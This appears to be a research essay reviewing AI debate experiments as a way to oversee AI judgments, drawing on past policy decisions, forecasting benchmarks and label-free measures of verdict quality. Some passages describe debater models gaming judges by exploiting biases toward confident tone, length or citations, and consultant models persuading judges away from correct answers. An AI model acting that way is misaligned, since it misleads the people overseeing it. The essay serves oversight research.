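In two experiments, debaters knew more than human judges about questions with known answers, though the questions were about facts, not decisions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about Covid-19, such as the claim that home-made cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. The claims came from a dataset whose creators had experts check them against scientific papers. Over three rounds, two copies of GPT-4o, with sources to cite, argued about whether a claim was true, and the judge could question them. Half of the 68 judges had mainstream views on Covid-19 and half were sceptics.

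Judges were right about 63.2% of claims before a debate and 70.1% after it. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate raised accuracy about equally for mainstream judges (6.9 points) and sceptics (7.0 points). Consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised sceptics' by 5.0. The largest advantage that Rahman and colleagues report for debate over consultancy is 15.2 points, among mainstream judges, and about half of it comes from consultancy making those judges less accurate. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge gave it up about half the time.

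These judges had lived through the pandemic, so they already knew something about it, and many had strong opinions. People who judge debates about vaccination policy will often be in the same position. However, Rahman and colleagues left out claims whose truth depended heavily on the date, whereas a past decision always depends on what people knew by a certain date. They also tested claims about climate change, but only with language models as judges.

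Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose subjects that most people know little about. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments. Some pairs concerned past policy, such as whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or concentrated on exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements, relying on what they had learned in training. Each human judge saw only one debate, and about half of the judges in each condition began with a false general belief about the subject.

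Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but judges who gave up a false belief and guessed at random would have risen to 50%, and with about 100 judges per condition, 57.6% isn't clearly above that. More confident judges were right more often. In a larger sample that included judges who later discussed the case in groups, 61% were right after the debate, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100.

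Combining the votes of several judges seemed to help more than having them discuss the question. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave groups an accuracy of 65.3% after the debates, up from 45.8%. When groups discussed the question after the debate, their members' accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. A test on past decisions could therefore collect several independent verdicts on each case instead of holding a discussion.

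### Judges who already have an answer

Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges, and these mostly knew the answers before the debate began:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |

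GPT-5.2 was the only one of the five models whose accuracy changed significantly. Carro and colleagues think the facts were probably in the models' training data, which left little room for improvement. By the memory formula, if Claude Sonnet 4 guessed whenever it didn't remember, its starting score of 85.3% means it remembered about 71% of the answers. An improvement of 10 points on the others would then have raised its score by only 3. We can learn very little about debate from this case, because both the debaters and the judge were informed.

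When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to take a false view of a subject, it chose the correct statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. A judge without any knowledge would have scored about 50%, so the instruction had committed a model that knew the answer to the wrong one instead of making it uninformed. Role-play is therefore unlikely to give researchers a judge that acts as if it had never heard of the swine flu programme.

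People can also combine what they know with what a model tells them, which can look like successful oversight. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) in which people who talked to a language model answered exam questions better than either people or the model alone. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest among people who sent none.

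Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. If a person knows a share *k* of the answers and the model is right about a share *q* of the others, their joint accuracy is

*k* + (1 − *k*)*q*.

This is the memory formula with the model's accuracy in place of the judge's. With invented values of 20% for *k* and 70% for *q*, the pair scores 76%, which beats the model alone even though the person never caught one of its mistakes. The advantage shrinks as models improve, and if the model is right 99% of the time, the person's knowledge adds only 0.2 percentage points.

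In their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues used questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, subjects that participants were unlikely to know. In the main experiment, 106 people each saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They knew that the model was right most of the time. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. People with the list got 73% of the questions right, and people without it got 74%. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%.

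The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. A judge who vaguely remembers that the swine flu programme was a fiasco may likewise count every weak argument for vaccination in a debate as confirmation of that memory.

An extended version, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), gives some reason to think that debate could reduce this problem. In a separate experiment, 192 people talked to GPT-3.5 about four questions each, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Overall, those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, which was not a significant difference. But those who read the arguments moved less towards the answer the model favoured. Someone who began undecided would on average have ended at 74% confidence in that answer after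 reading both arguments, and at 83% otherwise. The people who read both arguments were also right more often when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that last comparison, so it needs repeating before a test relies on it.

### Debaters who remember which side was right

A debater's memory of the outcome can affect a debate even if the judge doesn't remember the outcome and the filter works perfectly. In the swine flu debate, one model has to argue for vaccinating everyone while remembering that no epidemic came. It may argue less convincingly, and the judge may notice.

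An earlier experiment, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), tested how models' beliefs affect their arguments. The researchers collected 300 subjective questions, many of them moral dilemmas. They asked four models for an opinion on each question five times, reworded the questions as a further check, and dropped any on which a model's opinion changed, which left 145. The models then debated one another, each arguing both sides of every question, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged.

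All four models were more persuasive on the side they believed. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which side the model believed, it preferred those the model had written against its own belief. It judged that they were clearer and more relevant and used more evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one doesn't hold may require more elaborate arguments, as lying does for people, though they doubt how far this comparison applies to AI.

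A simpler possible explanation for the persuasion result is that the judge shared most of the debaters' opinions, so the side a debater believed tended to win because the judge believed it too. The judge usually chose the same side of a question whoever argued for it, with 84.5% agreement across debates in which both models spoke at the same time. The experiment had no answer key and no human judges, so it can't rule this explanation out.

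Remembering an outcome is also different from holding a moral opinion, so the results may not carry over. If they do, the model defending mass vaccination would lose more often than it deserved to, even though experts might rate its arguments highly. Researchers could look for this by comparing debates about older decisions, whose outcomes the debaters know, with debates about decisions too recent for them to know the outcome. If the side favoured by the outcome wins more often only in the older cases, the debaters' memories may be responsible.

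The side a model chooses to defend is a poor test of what it has memorized. In the same experiment, models often switched to the side that matched a description of the judge, and rarely switched without one. A debater may choose to defend mass vaccination only because it predicts that the judge favors vaccines.

### Forecasting an outcome and looking it up

Two experiments on prediction markets, where people bet on events, show the difference between predicting an outcome and reading it. In both, groups of models exchanged reasons and revised their answers without a separate judge, so neither experiment tested debate itself.

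*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used 375 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with up to 30 documents per question, all collected before the result. Three copies of GPT-5.4 mini each received the half of the documents that seemed most relevant, plus a different share of the rest. They made forecasts, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. Their combined forecasts were right 77.9% of the time, 4 to 8 percentage points better than the strongest alternative methods. Most of the gain disappeared when every copy had the same documents.

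Li and colleagues explain this by how closely the forecasters' errors match. Let *s* be the weight of shared evidence in each forecaster's error. If shared and private evidence cause errors of the same size, independently of one another, the correlation between two forecasters' errors is

*s*² / (*s*² + (1 − *s*)²).

The correlation is 1 when all the evidence is shared, 0.94 when *s* is 0.8, and 0.5 when *s* is 0.5. Forecasters can correct one another when their errors differ, but they only become more confident in errors they share.

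This fits the setup in which nobody knows the outcome, provided the model hadn't learned the results in training. It is still easier than judging from a case file that ends on the decision date, because a document from the day before a result may make the answer obvious.

Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped little when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Researchers could therefore create an information gap, without revealing the outcome, by giving both debaters the full case file and the judge only a two-page summary. Giving each debater different documents would be riskier, because a debater trying to win could keep quiet about a document that helped the other side.

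In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a thesis by Kota (2026), three models had to determine the outcomes of past events. The 1,189 questions came from the prediction market Kalshi and concerned events that ended after April 2025. For each question, all three models received the same search results, which included pages published up to a day after the market settled. The models could often read the answer in these results, so the setup resembles a debate in which everyone knows the outcome.

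When the models answered separately and Kota weighted their votes by confidence, they were right 83.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the best single model. When the models discussed the question and revised their answers, accuracy fell to about 76%, lower than any of them scored alone. Kota attributes the drop to confidently wrong models persuading the others. In 2026, Carro and colleagues also found that accuracy fell, from 49.0% to 44.0%, when they required panels of three identical models to reach a consensus after a debate.

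Discussion helped when the models had different evidence and hurt when they had the same evidence, as the theory predicts. But the two market experiments also used different models, questions and discussion rules, so the contrast is only suggestive evidence for the theory.

Kota's results are more directly useful for building answer keys. Even with the search results, the best model got more than one question in six wrong, so a single model isn't reliable enough to settle event questions. All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of questions, and on those they were right 97.9% of the time. With 350 event questions of similar difficulty, a researcher could accept about 165 answers automatically, expect three or four mistakes among them, and have people check the other 185 or so.

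### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to stage debates on a set of past policy or business decisions and compare the verdicts with what happened. The closest is *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026), in which AI agents with different roles, such as assessing the economy or managing risk, discussed how to invest in 17 market situations from 2021 to 2025. After three rounds, a judge chose the portfolio. The models probably remember some of those years, and 17 cases are far too few to measure judge accuracy, since a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 24 points. The agents also tended to converge on similar portfolios, especially when markets were under severe stress, so the judge sometimes had little disagreement to assess.

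*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) describes a system that won 17 of 20 simulated rounds of competitive policy debate against opening arguments written by people. Another AI model picked the winners from the transcripts, so the result measures persuasion, not whether the winning policies would have worked.

Researchers could build a better test with existing methods. They could collect about 350 local government decisions whose results came after the debaters' knowledge cutoff. For a city that raised bus fares, the question might be whether passengers made fewer journeys in the following year. One copy of a strong model would argue for "yes" and another for "no", both using the full case file and no internet search. Judges from elsewhere would read a short summary and report whether they recognised the case before judging the debate.

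Because the models don't already know the results, researchers can control who does by adding one page to the debaters' instructions. They would run each case in five ways, with different judges each time:

- The judge reads only the summary.
- The judge reads the full case file without a debate.
- The debaters have the case file but not the outcome.
- The debaters also have the outcome and may quote it.
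- The debaters have the outcome, but a filter removes later events from their speeches.

Comparing judges of the uninformed debates with judges who read the full file would show whether debate improves foresight or only saves reading. The debates in which debaters quote the outcome would show how well they can convey it. If judges do better in the filtered debates than in the uninformed ones, the filter is probably letting through some knowledge of the outcome. Researchers could test this by giving some debaters a false outcome, which should make judges less accurate if the filter leaks.

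Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% takes about 350 cases per condition, or roughly 1,800 verdicts in total. If each verdict took about 11 minutes, as sessions did in Rahman and colleagues' study, judging would take 320 hours, plus time to read the longer case files. If luck reduced the measured gain as much as in the earlier example, the study would need thousands of cases per condition, and finding that many comparable decisions would be much harder than paying the judges.

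A smaller project could start with old decisions. When the debaters are supposed to know the outcome, it doesn't matter if a model learned it in training, so researchers could use current models and decades of records. They would only need human judges who don't know how the cases ended. Most recommendations of a vaccine committee in the 1980s would therefore be suitable, but the Cuban missile crisis would not.

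## Checking label-free measures of debate against known outcomes

Nobody can yet check the verdict of a debate about whether a city should raise its bus fares next year. Researchers can still record how confident the judge was, whether other judges agreed, and whether the verdict changed when the debaters swapped sides. They can test whether these measures are a good reason to trust a verdict by computing them on past decisions with reference answers and checking whether confident, unanimous and stable verdicts are right more often.

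### Five measures and why they seem reassuring

| Measure | What researchers record | Why a high score seems reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| Swap stability | Whether the judge picks the same answer after the debaters swap sides or speaking order | The verdict doesn't depend on who spoke or when |
| Agreement | How often separate judges reach the same verdict | The debate made the answer clear |
| Confidence | How sure the judge is of the verdict | The judge has good reasons for it |
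| Change of opinion | How often judges change their answer after the debate | They learned something |
| Consistency | Whether verdicts on related questions fit together | The judge has a coherent view of the subject |

*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbots' answers, gives a rule for measuring swap stability that also works for debates. When the two texts switch places, a vote for the text shown first should become a vote for the text shown second, and a tie should stay a tie. The swap error is the share of verdicts that break this rule.

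Some verdicts change even when nothing is swapped. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested 15 comparisons in which one competitor was expected to win, and ran each model judge ten times. Only 8 of the 15 expected results held under every judge, and two of the seven failures came from a judge whose verdicts varied between runs. If a judge changes 8% of its verdicts when it is rerun on the same debate and 10% after a swap, the swap explains very little of that 10%.

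Raw agreement can also mislead, because judges with the same leaning agree often by chance. Researchers usually correct for this with

corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Suppose two judges each vote for action in 80% of cases. They would agree 68% of the time even if their votes were unrelated. If they actually agree 84% of the time, their agreement corrected for chance is 0.16 / 0.32, or only 0.5.

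### A measure that needs the answer

The agent score difference also compares what happens when an AI argues for each side, but nobody can compute it without an answer key. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, proposed it as a way of measuring how far a protocol rewards an AI for telling the truth. An AI argues for the true answer in one session and for the false answer in another. Each time, the judge gives a probability for the answer that the AI defended. Then

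agent score difference = log(probability when defending the true answer) − log(probability when defending the false answer).

In their example, the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 and the false one 0.6, so the difference between the natural logs of the two probabilities is about 0.29. A positive value means that an AI trained to be believed would do better by telling the truth. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from different sessions.

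Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer the agent score difference to judge accuracy because accuracy can be high without any oversight. They imagine a protocol in which the AI chooses its own answer and the judge believes whatever it says. Current models usually choose the right answer to easy questions, so the judge would be right most of the time. But the judge would believe a lie just as readily, so the agent score difference would be zero.

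They tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, using GPT-4o mini as the judge and giving some of the stronger models a calculator. Debate had the largest agent score difference of the protocols they tested. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge decide alone.

Suppose a judge of the swine flu case gives 0.8 to an AI defending a stockpile and 0.6 to one defending mass vaccination. The agent score difference is +0.29 if the stockpile was the right choice and −0.29 if vaccination was. Without a reference answer, researchers know only that the judge found the position for the stockpile easier to believe.

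### Checking a measure step by step

A check of any label-free measure could go as follows:

1. Choose the cases by a rule, such as every decision in a register over five years, before looking at any results.
2. Fix the reference answer and the value criterion for each case, for example "more bus journeys in the following year".
3. Run each debate three times: as planned, again without changes, and with the debaters' sides swapped.
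4. Compute the measure without access to the reference answers, using cut-offs chosen in advance, such as counting a judge as confident from 75 out of 100.
5. Compare the accuracy of the verdicts that score well with the accuracy of those that score badly.
6. Repeat the whole check on cases whose outcomes the models don't remember.

The cut-offs matter because researchers who try each of five measures with four cut-offs make 20 comparisons. At the usual 5% level, about one of these will look significant even if none of the measures works.

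As an invented example, take 200 verdicts, of which 140 survive a swap of sides. Of these 140, 91 are right, or 65%. Of the other 60, 30 are right, or 50%. The lead of 15 percentage points has a standard error of

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 140 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.076,

or about 7.6 points, so it only just passes the usual test of significance. If the reference answers simply followed the outcomes, luck would also shrink the lead. With the 60% and 40% success rates used earlier, a true lead of 15 points would show up as 3.

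Memory is a bigger problem for this measure. A judge that remembers how a case ended will give the same verdict when the debaters swap sides, so verdicts based on memory count as stable. If the judge remembered the outcomes of 50 of the 140 cases and got them all right, it was right on only 41 of the other 90, or 46%, and the lead disappears. Researchers rarely know which verdicts came from memory, so they need the repeat on unfamiliar cases.

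The example has another weakness, which would remain even if the judge remembered nothing. When there are two options and the verdict flips after a swap, one of the two verdicts must be right and the other wrong. Averaged over both runs, unstable verdicts are therefore right exactly half the time, however good or bad the debates were. If *s* is the share of stable verdicts and *x* is their accuracy, the judge's overall accuracy is

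*sx* + (1 − *s*)/2.

Any judge that beats chance overall will therefore be more accurate on its stable verdicts than on its unstable ones. The gap in the example shows that the judge beat chance, which researchers could have learned from its overall accuracy alone. The same applies when comparing cases where two judges agree with cases where they disagree, since one of them must be right whenever they disagree.

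A more useful question is whether a protocol that makes verdicts more stable also makes them more accurate. In the example, *s* is 70%, *x* is 65% and overall accuracy is 60.5%. A new debate format might raise stability to 90%, partly because the debaters find misleading arguments that work from either side. If *x* fell to 58%, overall accuracy would fall to 57.2%, but a researcher who looked only at stability would think the new format was much better.

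Confidence has no such built-in advantage. Confident judges could easily be less accurate than doubtful ones, so researchers learn something if they find that confident judges are more accurate.

### Do steadier judges make fewer mistakes?

The best evidence for label-free measures comes from Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They gave 13 language models 650 questions with six answers each and had them compare every pair of answers in both orders. One measure was the share of pairs on which the verdict changed with the order. The other was the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for them all to fit a single ranking. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for instance, at least one of those verdicts is wrong.

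Feng and colleagues then compared these scores with the models' error rates on two benchmarks that have reference labels. The rank correlations were between 0.79 and 0.89, so less consistent models tended to make more mistakes. This is good evidence for using such measures to choose a judge. It doesn't show that a given judge's stable verdicts deserve more trust than its other verdicts, because stronger models may be both more consistent and more accurate. A low contradiction score doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a judge that ranked every set of answers in reverse order of quality would never contradict itself.

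In the same work, discussion among judges made their verdicts less stable in three of the four comparisons, which is a reason to be careful with debate among judges. ChatEval has several copies of a model discuss the answers before deciding. With it, a small Qwen model changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed on 33% of the easier pairs, compared with 13% when it judged alone. Panels of different models that voted without debating were slightly more stable than their best member.

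Human verdicts on the two orders also conflicted, for 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33.2% of the harder ones. Feng and colleagues had different people judge each order, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between people as well as any effect of order.

A judge can also be stable because it has a fixed bias. *mimeo* (2026), which tests AI instructions compiled from experts' public writings, reports that two of its model judges preferred a stereotype of the expert. The same two were the most consistent on that question when the order of the answers was swapped. This result is exploratory and comes from only a few judges, but it is unsurprising, because a preference for stereotypes doesn't depend on which answer comes first.

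Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They write that an earlier benchmark's label-free self-consistency score "cannot distinguish a biased judgment from an inherently erroneous one". Their own benchmark therefore counts a bias only when the judge was originally right and an irrelevant change, such as a more confident tone, made its judgment wrong, so it needs reference answers.

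### When everyone agrees on the wrong answer

Agreement between judges is limited evidence that a result is sound, although researchers often rely on it. In *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026), three language models scored 20 outputs from different ways of combining AI agents. All three rated a structured discussion above an unstructured debate, and the paper concludes that this rules out the bias of a single judge as an explanation. But the three models could share a bias, and they scored only general quality, on four outputs per method. Their rankings also differed, as GPT-4o gave its highest average score to a method that Gemini placed fourth out of five.

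Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested whether agreement and accuracy rise together. Three copies of a small open model answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own over three rounds. In a control condition, the copies had the same number of rounds but never saw one another's answers. The researchers repeated this with three different models on 2,400 questions, 1,700 of which had a reference answer or a target behaviour.

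On multiple-choice questions with a reference answer, the majority was 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate after the exchange than in the first vote, though the smallest of these gains could be due to chance. The exchange also made all three copies agree on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often than in the control condition.

Public policy questions showed some of the largest effects on agreement. The benchmark has 100 of them, including whether legislators should face strict term limits. With Qwen3.5-9B, the exchange raised the rate of unanimity by 34 points over the control condition. These questions have no reference answers, so nobody can tell whether the extra agreement was on better answers. Researchers would have the same problem with a debate about next year's bus fares.

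Batra and colleagues also estimate how many independent opinions the three copies amount to. If ρ is the correlation between the copies' being right, the number is

3 / (1 + 2ρ).

The effective number of independent copies is 3 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds on questions where the copies had first disagreed, it was 1.02 to 1.07, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control condition. By then, 94% to 99% of the groups that had started out divided were unanimous, so agreement could not help anyone identify which groups were right.

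This experiment doesn't measure debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, because there was no separate judge and nobody assigned the copies opposing sides. Its result is still another reason to collect independent verdicts instead of holding a discussion. Results from Carro and colleagues also support collecting verdicts independently. In their panels of three identical models, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time during discussion, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%.

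The makeup of the panel seems to matter. In panels of identical models, minority judges were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. In panels of seven judges drawn from several models, minority judges did the opposite, giving up right answers 11% of the time and wrong ones 28% of the time. The mixed panels also used different personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. If the result holds up, agreement among different models is better evidence that an answer is right than agreement among copies of one model.

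### Confidence and changes of opinion

For human judges, stated confidence has the best record so far of predicting which verdicts are right. In Carro and colleagues' debates, judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 for 27.6% of verdicts. Those verdicts were right 75% of the time, compared with about 56% for the rest. If this holds for policy cases, a city could act on the confident verdicts and send the others to a longer review.

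But the same experiment shows that confidence is a limited way to compare protocols. Consultancy made judges more confident without making them more accurate, so a researcher who compared average confidence before and after a session would have counted it as a success.

The number of judges who change their minds is even less informative, because it doesn't distinguish changes toward the correct answer from changes away from it. Many answers changed both with human judges and with Gemma-3-4B, a small model, as the judge, but debate made the humans more accurate and lowered Gemma's accuracy from 72% to 48%.

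The reasons a model gives for changing its answer may not explain the change either. Batra and colleagues looked at cases where a copy of Qwen changed its answer after reading the others. When they forced it to answer before writing any reasoning of its own, it already gave the new answer 65% of the time, compared with 22% in the control condition. Much of the reasoning seems to come after the decision, so a thoughtful explanation from a model judge is weak evidence that the reasons it gives are what persuaded it.

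Carro and colleagues also tested consistency across related questions. Some judges read a debate on one aspect of a subject and then answered a question about another. They were right 58% of the time, which was not clearly better than chance. Even strong consistency would not have shown that the judges were accurate, because someone convinced that supersonic airliners never existed could answer every question about them consistently and get most of them wrong.

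### From resolved questions to open ones

Suppose confidence passes the check, with confident verdicts proving more accurate on several hundred recent local decisions. To use it on decisions whose outcomes are still unknown, researchers must also assume that confidence is related to correctness in the same way on open questions as on resolved ones. There are several reasons to doubt this assumption.

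People disagree about values on open questions, but the check removes this disagreement by fixing a criterion, such as the number of bus journeys. Without a fixed criterion, two judges may agree on term limits because they have similar politics, and for the same reason their verdicts will stay the same whichever side speaks first. Agreement and stability could therefore look more meaningful in the check than they are on open questions.

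Open questions also tend to take longer to resolve. A judge may have good reason to be confident about bus journeys next year, but the effects of a pension reform depend on thirty years of wages, birth rates and later governments. Researchers can't easily add such long-term cases to the check, because a decision whose effects took thirty years to appear is at least thirty years old, and its outcome may well be in the models' training data.

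Many decisions have to be left out of the test because nobody can tell what the rejected option would have led to, so they have no reference answer. The remaining cases have a lottery, a good comparison group or an obvious result, and their arguments are probably easier to judge as well. A measure that works on these cases may still fail on the decisions that were too unclear to include.

The last reason is that debaters may learn to produce a high score. If a company trains its models to win verdicts that stay the same when the speaking order is swapped, the models may find arguments that exploit a judge's habits. Zhou and colleagues list a dozen biases in model judges, including preferences for longer answers, for citations (correct or not), for a confident tone and for whatever most people are said to believe. A speech that exploits these biases can work equally well in either order. A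 check done before this training is weak evidence about the debaters it produces, so researchers would have to repeat the check with each new version.

Defenders of the check can reply that it still lets researchers reject measures that fail on resolved cases. If unanimous verdicts are no more accurate than split ones when the answers are known, anyone who relies on unanimity for next year's decisions has to explain why it would work better there. This is a good reply if the check included enough verdicts to detect a real difference. With 140 high-scoring and 60 low-scoring verdicts, as in the invented example, researchers would miss a true lead of 10 points about three times in four.

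They can also test part of the premise. For example, they could choose a confidence cut-off using transport decisions and see whether it still works for school closures, or choose it using one-year results and test it on five-year results. If the relationship doesn't hold across two kinds of resolved case, there is little reason to expect it to hold for open ones.

### What AI forecasting suggests about the premise

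AI forecasting is further along than debate and faces a similar problem, since its successes so far are on questions with clear-cut outcomes. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, where participants give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet. Epoch AI points out that this rules out contamination from training. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence, discounts claims that models beat the best human forecasters if those claims are based on events that had already been decided.

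In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, were still modestly ahead of the best models. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites.

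The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to extrapolate how they would do on newer questions, and it acknowledges that this becomes less reliable with time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound.

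Another problem is that a system could score well on ForecastBench's market questions by copying the current market price, which forecasters are given (Dominus, 2026, *The copier line*). By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters' median. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they had been shown, and none clearly did better. Copying the market wouldn't help with a local decision that nobody is betting on.

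In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written in November 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) accepts that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on traditional questions, and asks how far this extends to other kinds. They have not yet been shown to do as well on conditional forecasts, such as how many people would die of Covid-19 if a government made vaccination compulsory. These are much closer to what a policy debate is about. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tried such questions about a year earlier and found that the models of the time did significantly worse on them. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement as models became more capable, but thought the models were still behind top superforecasters. The institute was working on an experiment to measure this.

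Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what effect a decision would have. In Alexander's example, the Democrats may win an election because the economy is already bad, and it may then stay bad whoever governs. The forecast "if they win, the economy will be weak" could then be accurate even though their victory did no harm. Similarly, a forecast that cities will lose passengers if they raise fares might be accurate only because cities raise fares when passengers are already leaving.

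He adds AI progress to the list because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. Skill on one kind of question doesn't guarantee skill on another, even for forecasters with long records of resolved questions. No label-free measure of debate has a comparable record.

The Forecasting Research Institute's method for studying causal forecasts would also suit debate. It uses Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. Two AI systems could debate whether a player should attack a neighbour or make peace, and researchers could then play out both choices many times. If the player wins 60% of games after one choice and 40% after the other, about 95 replays of each would usually be enough to tell which is better. The replays would provide the counterfactual that historical cases lack and average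 out luck. On a newly generated map, the models would have no outcome to remember.

Researchers could then check all five label-free measures against reference answers that come close to measuring decision quality. Winning in Freeciv would still be defined in advance, and governments can rarely define success that way. Alexander sees no obvious reason for the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts to differ between Freeciv and the real world. It is unknown whether debates would also behave similarly in both settings, but a measure that couldn't identify the better verdicts in the game would be a poor guide to real policy decisions such as pension reform.
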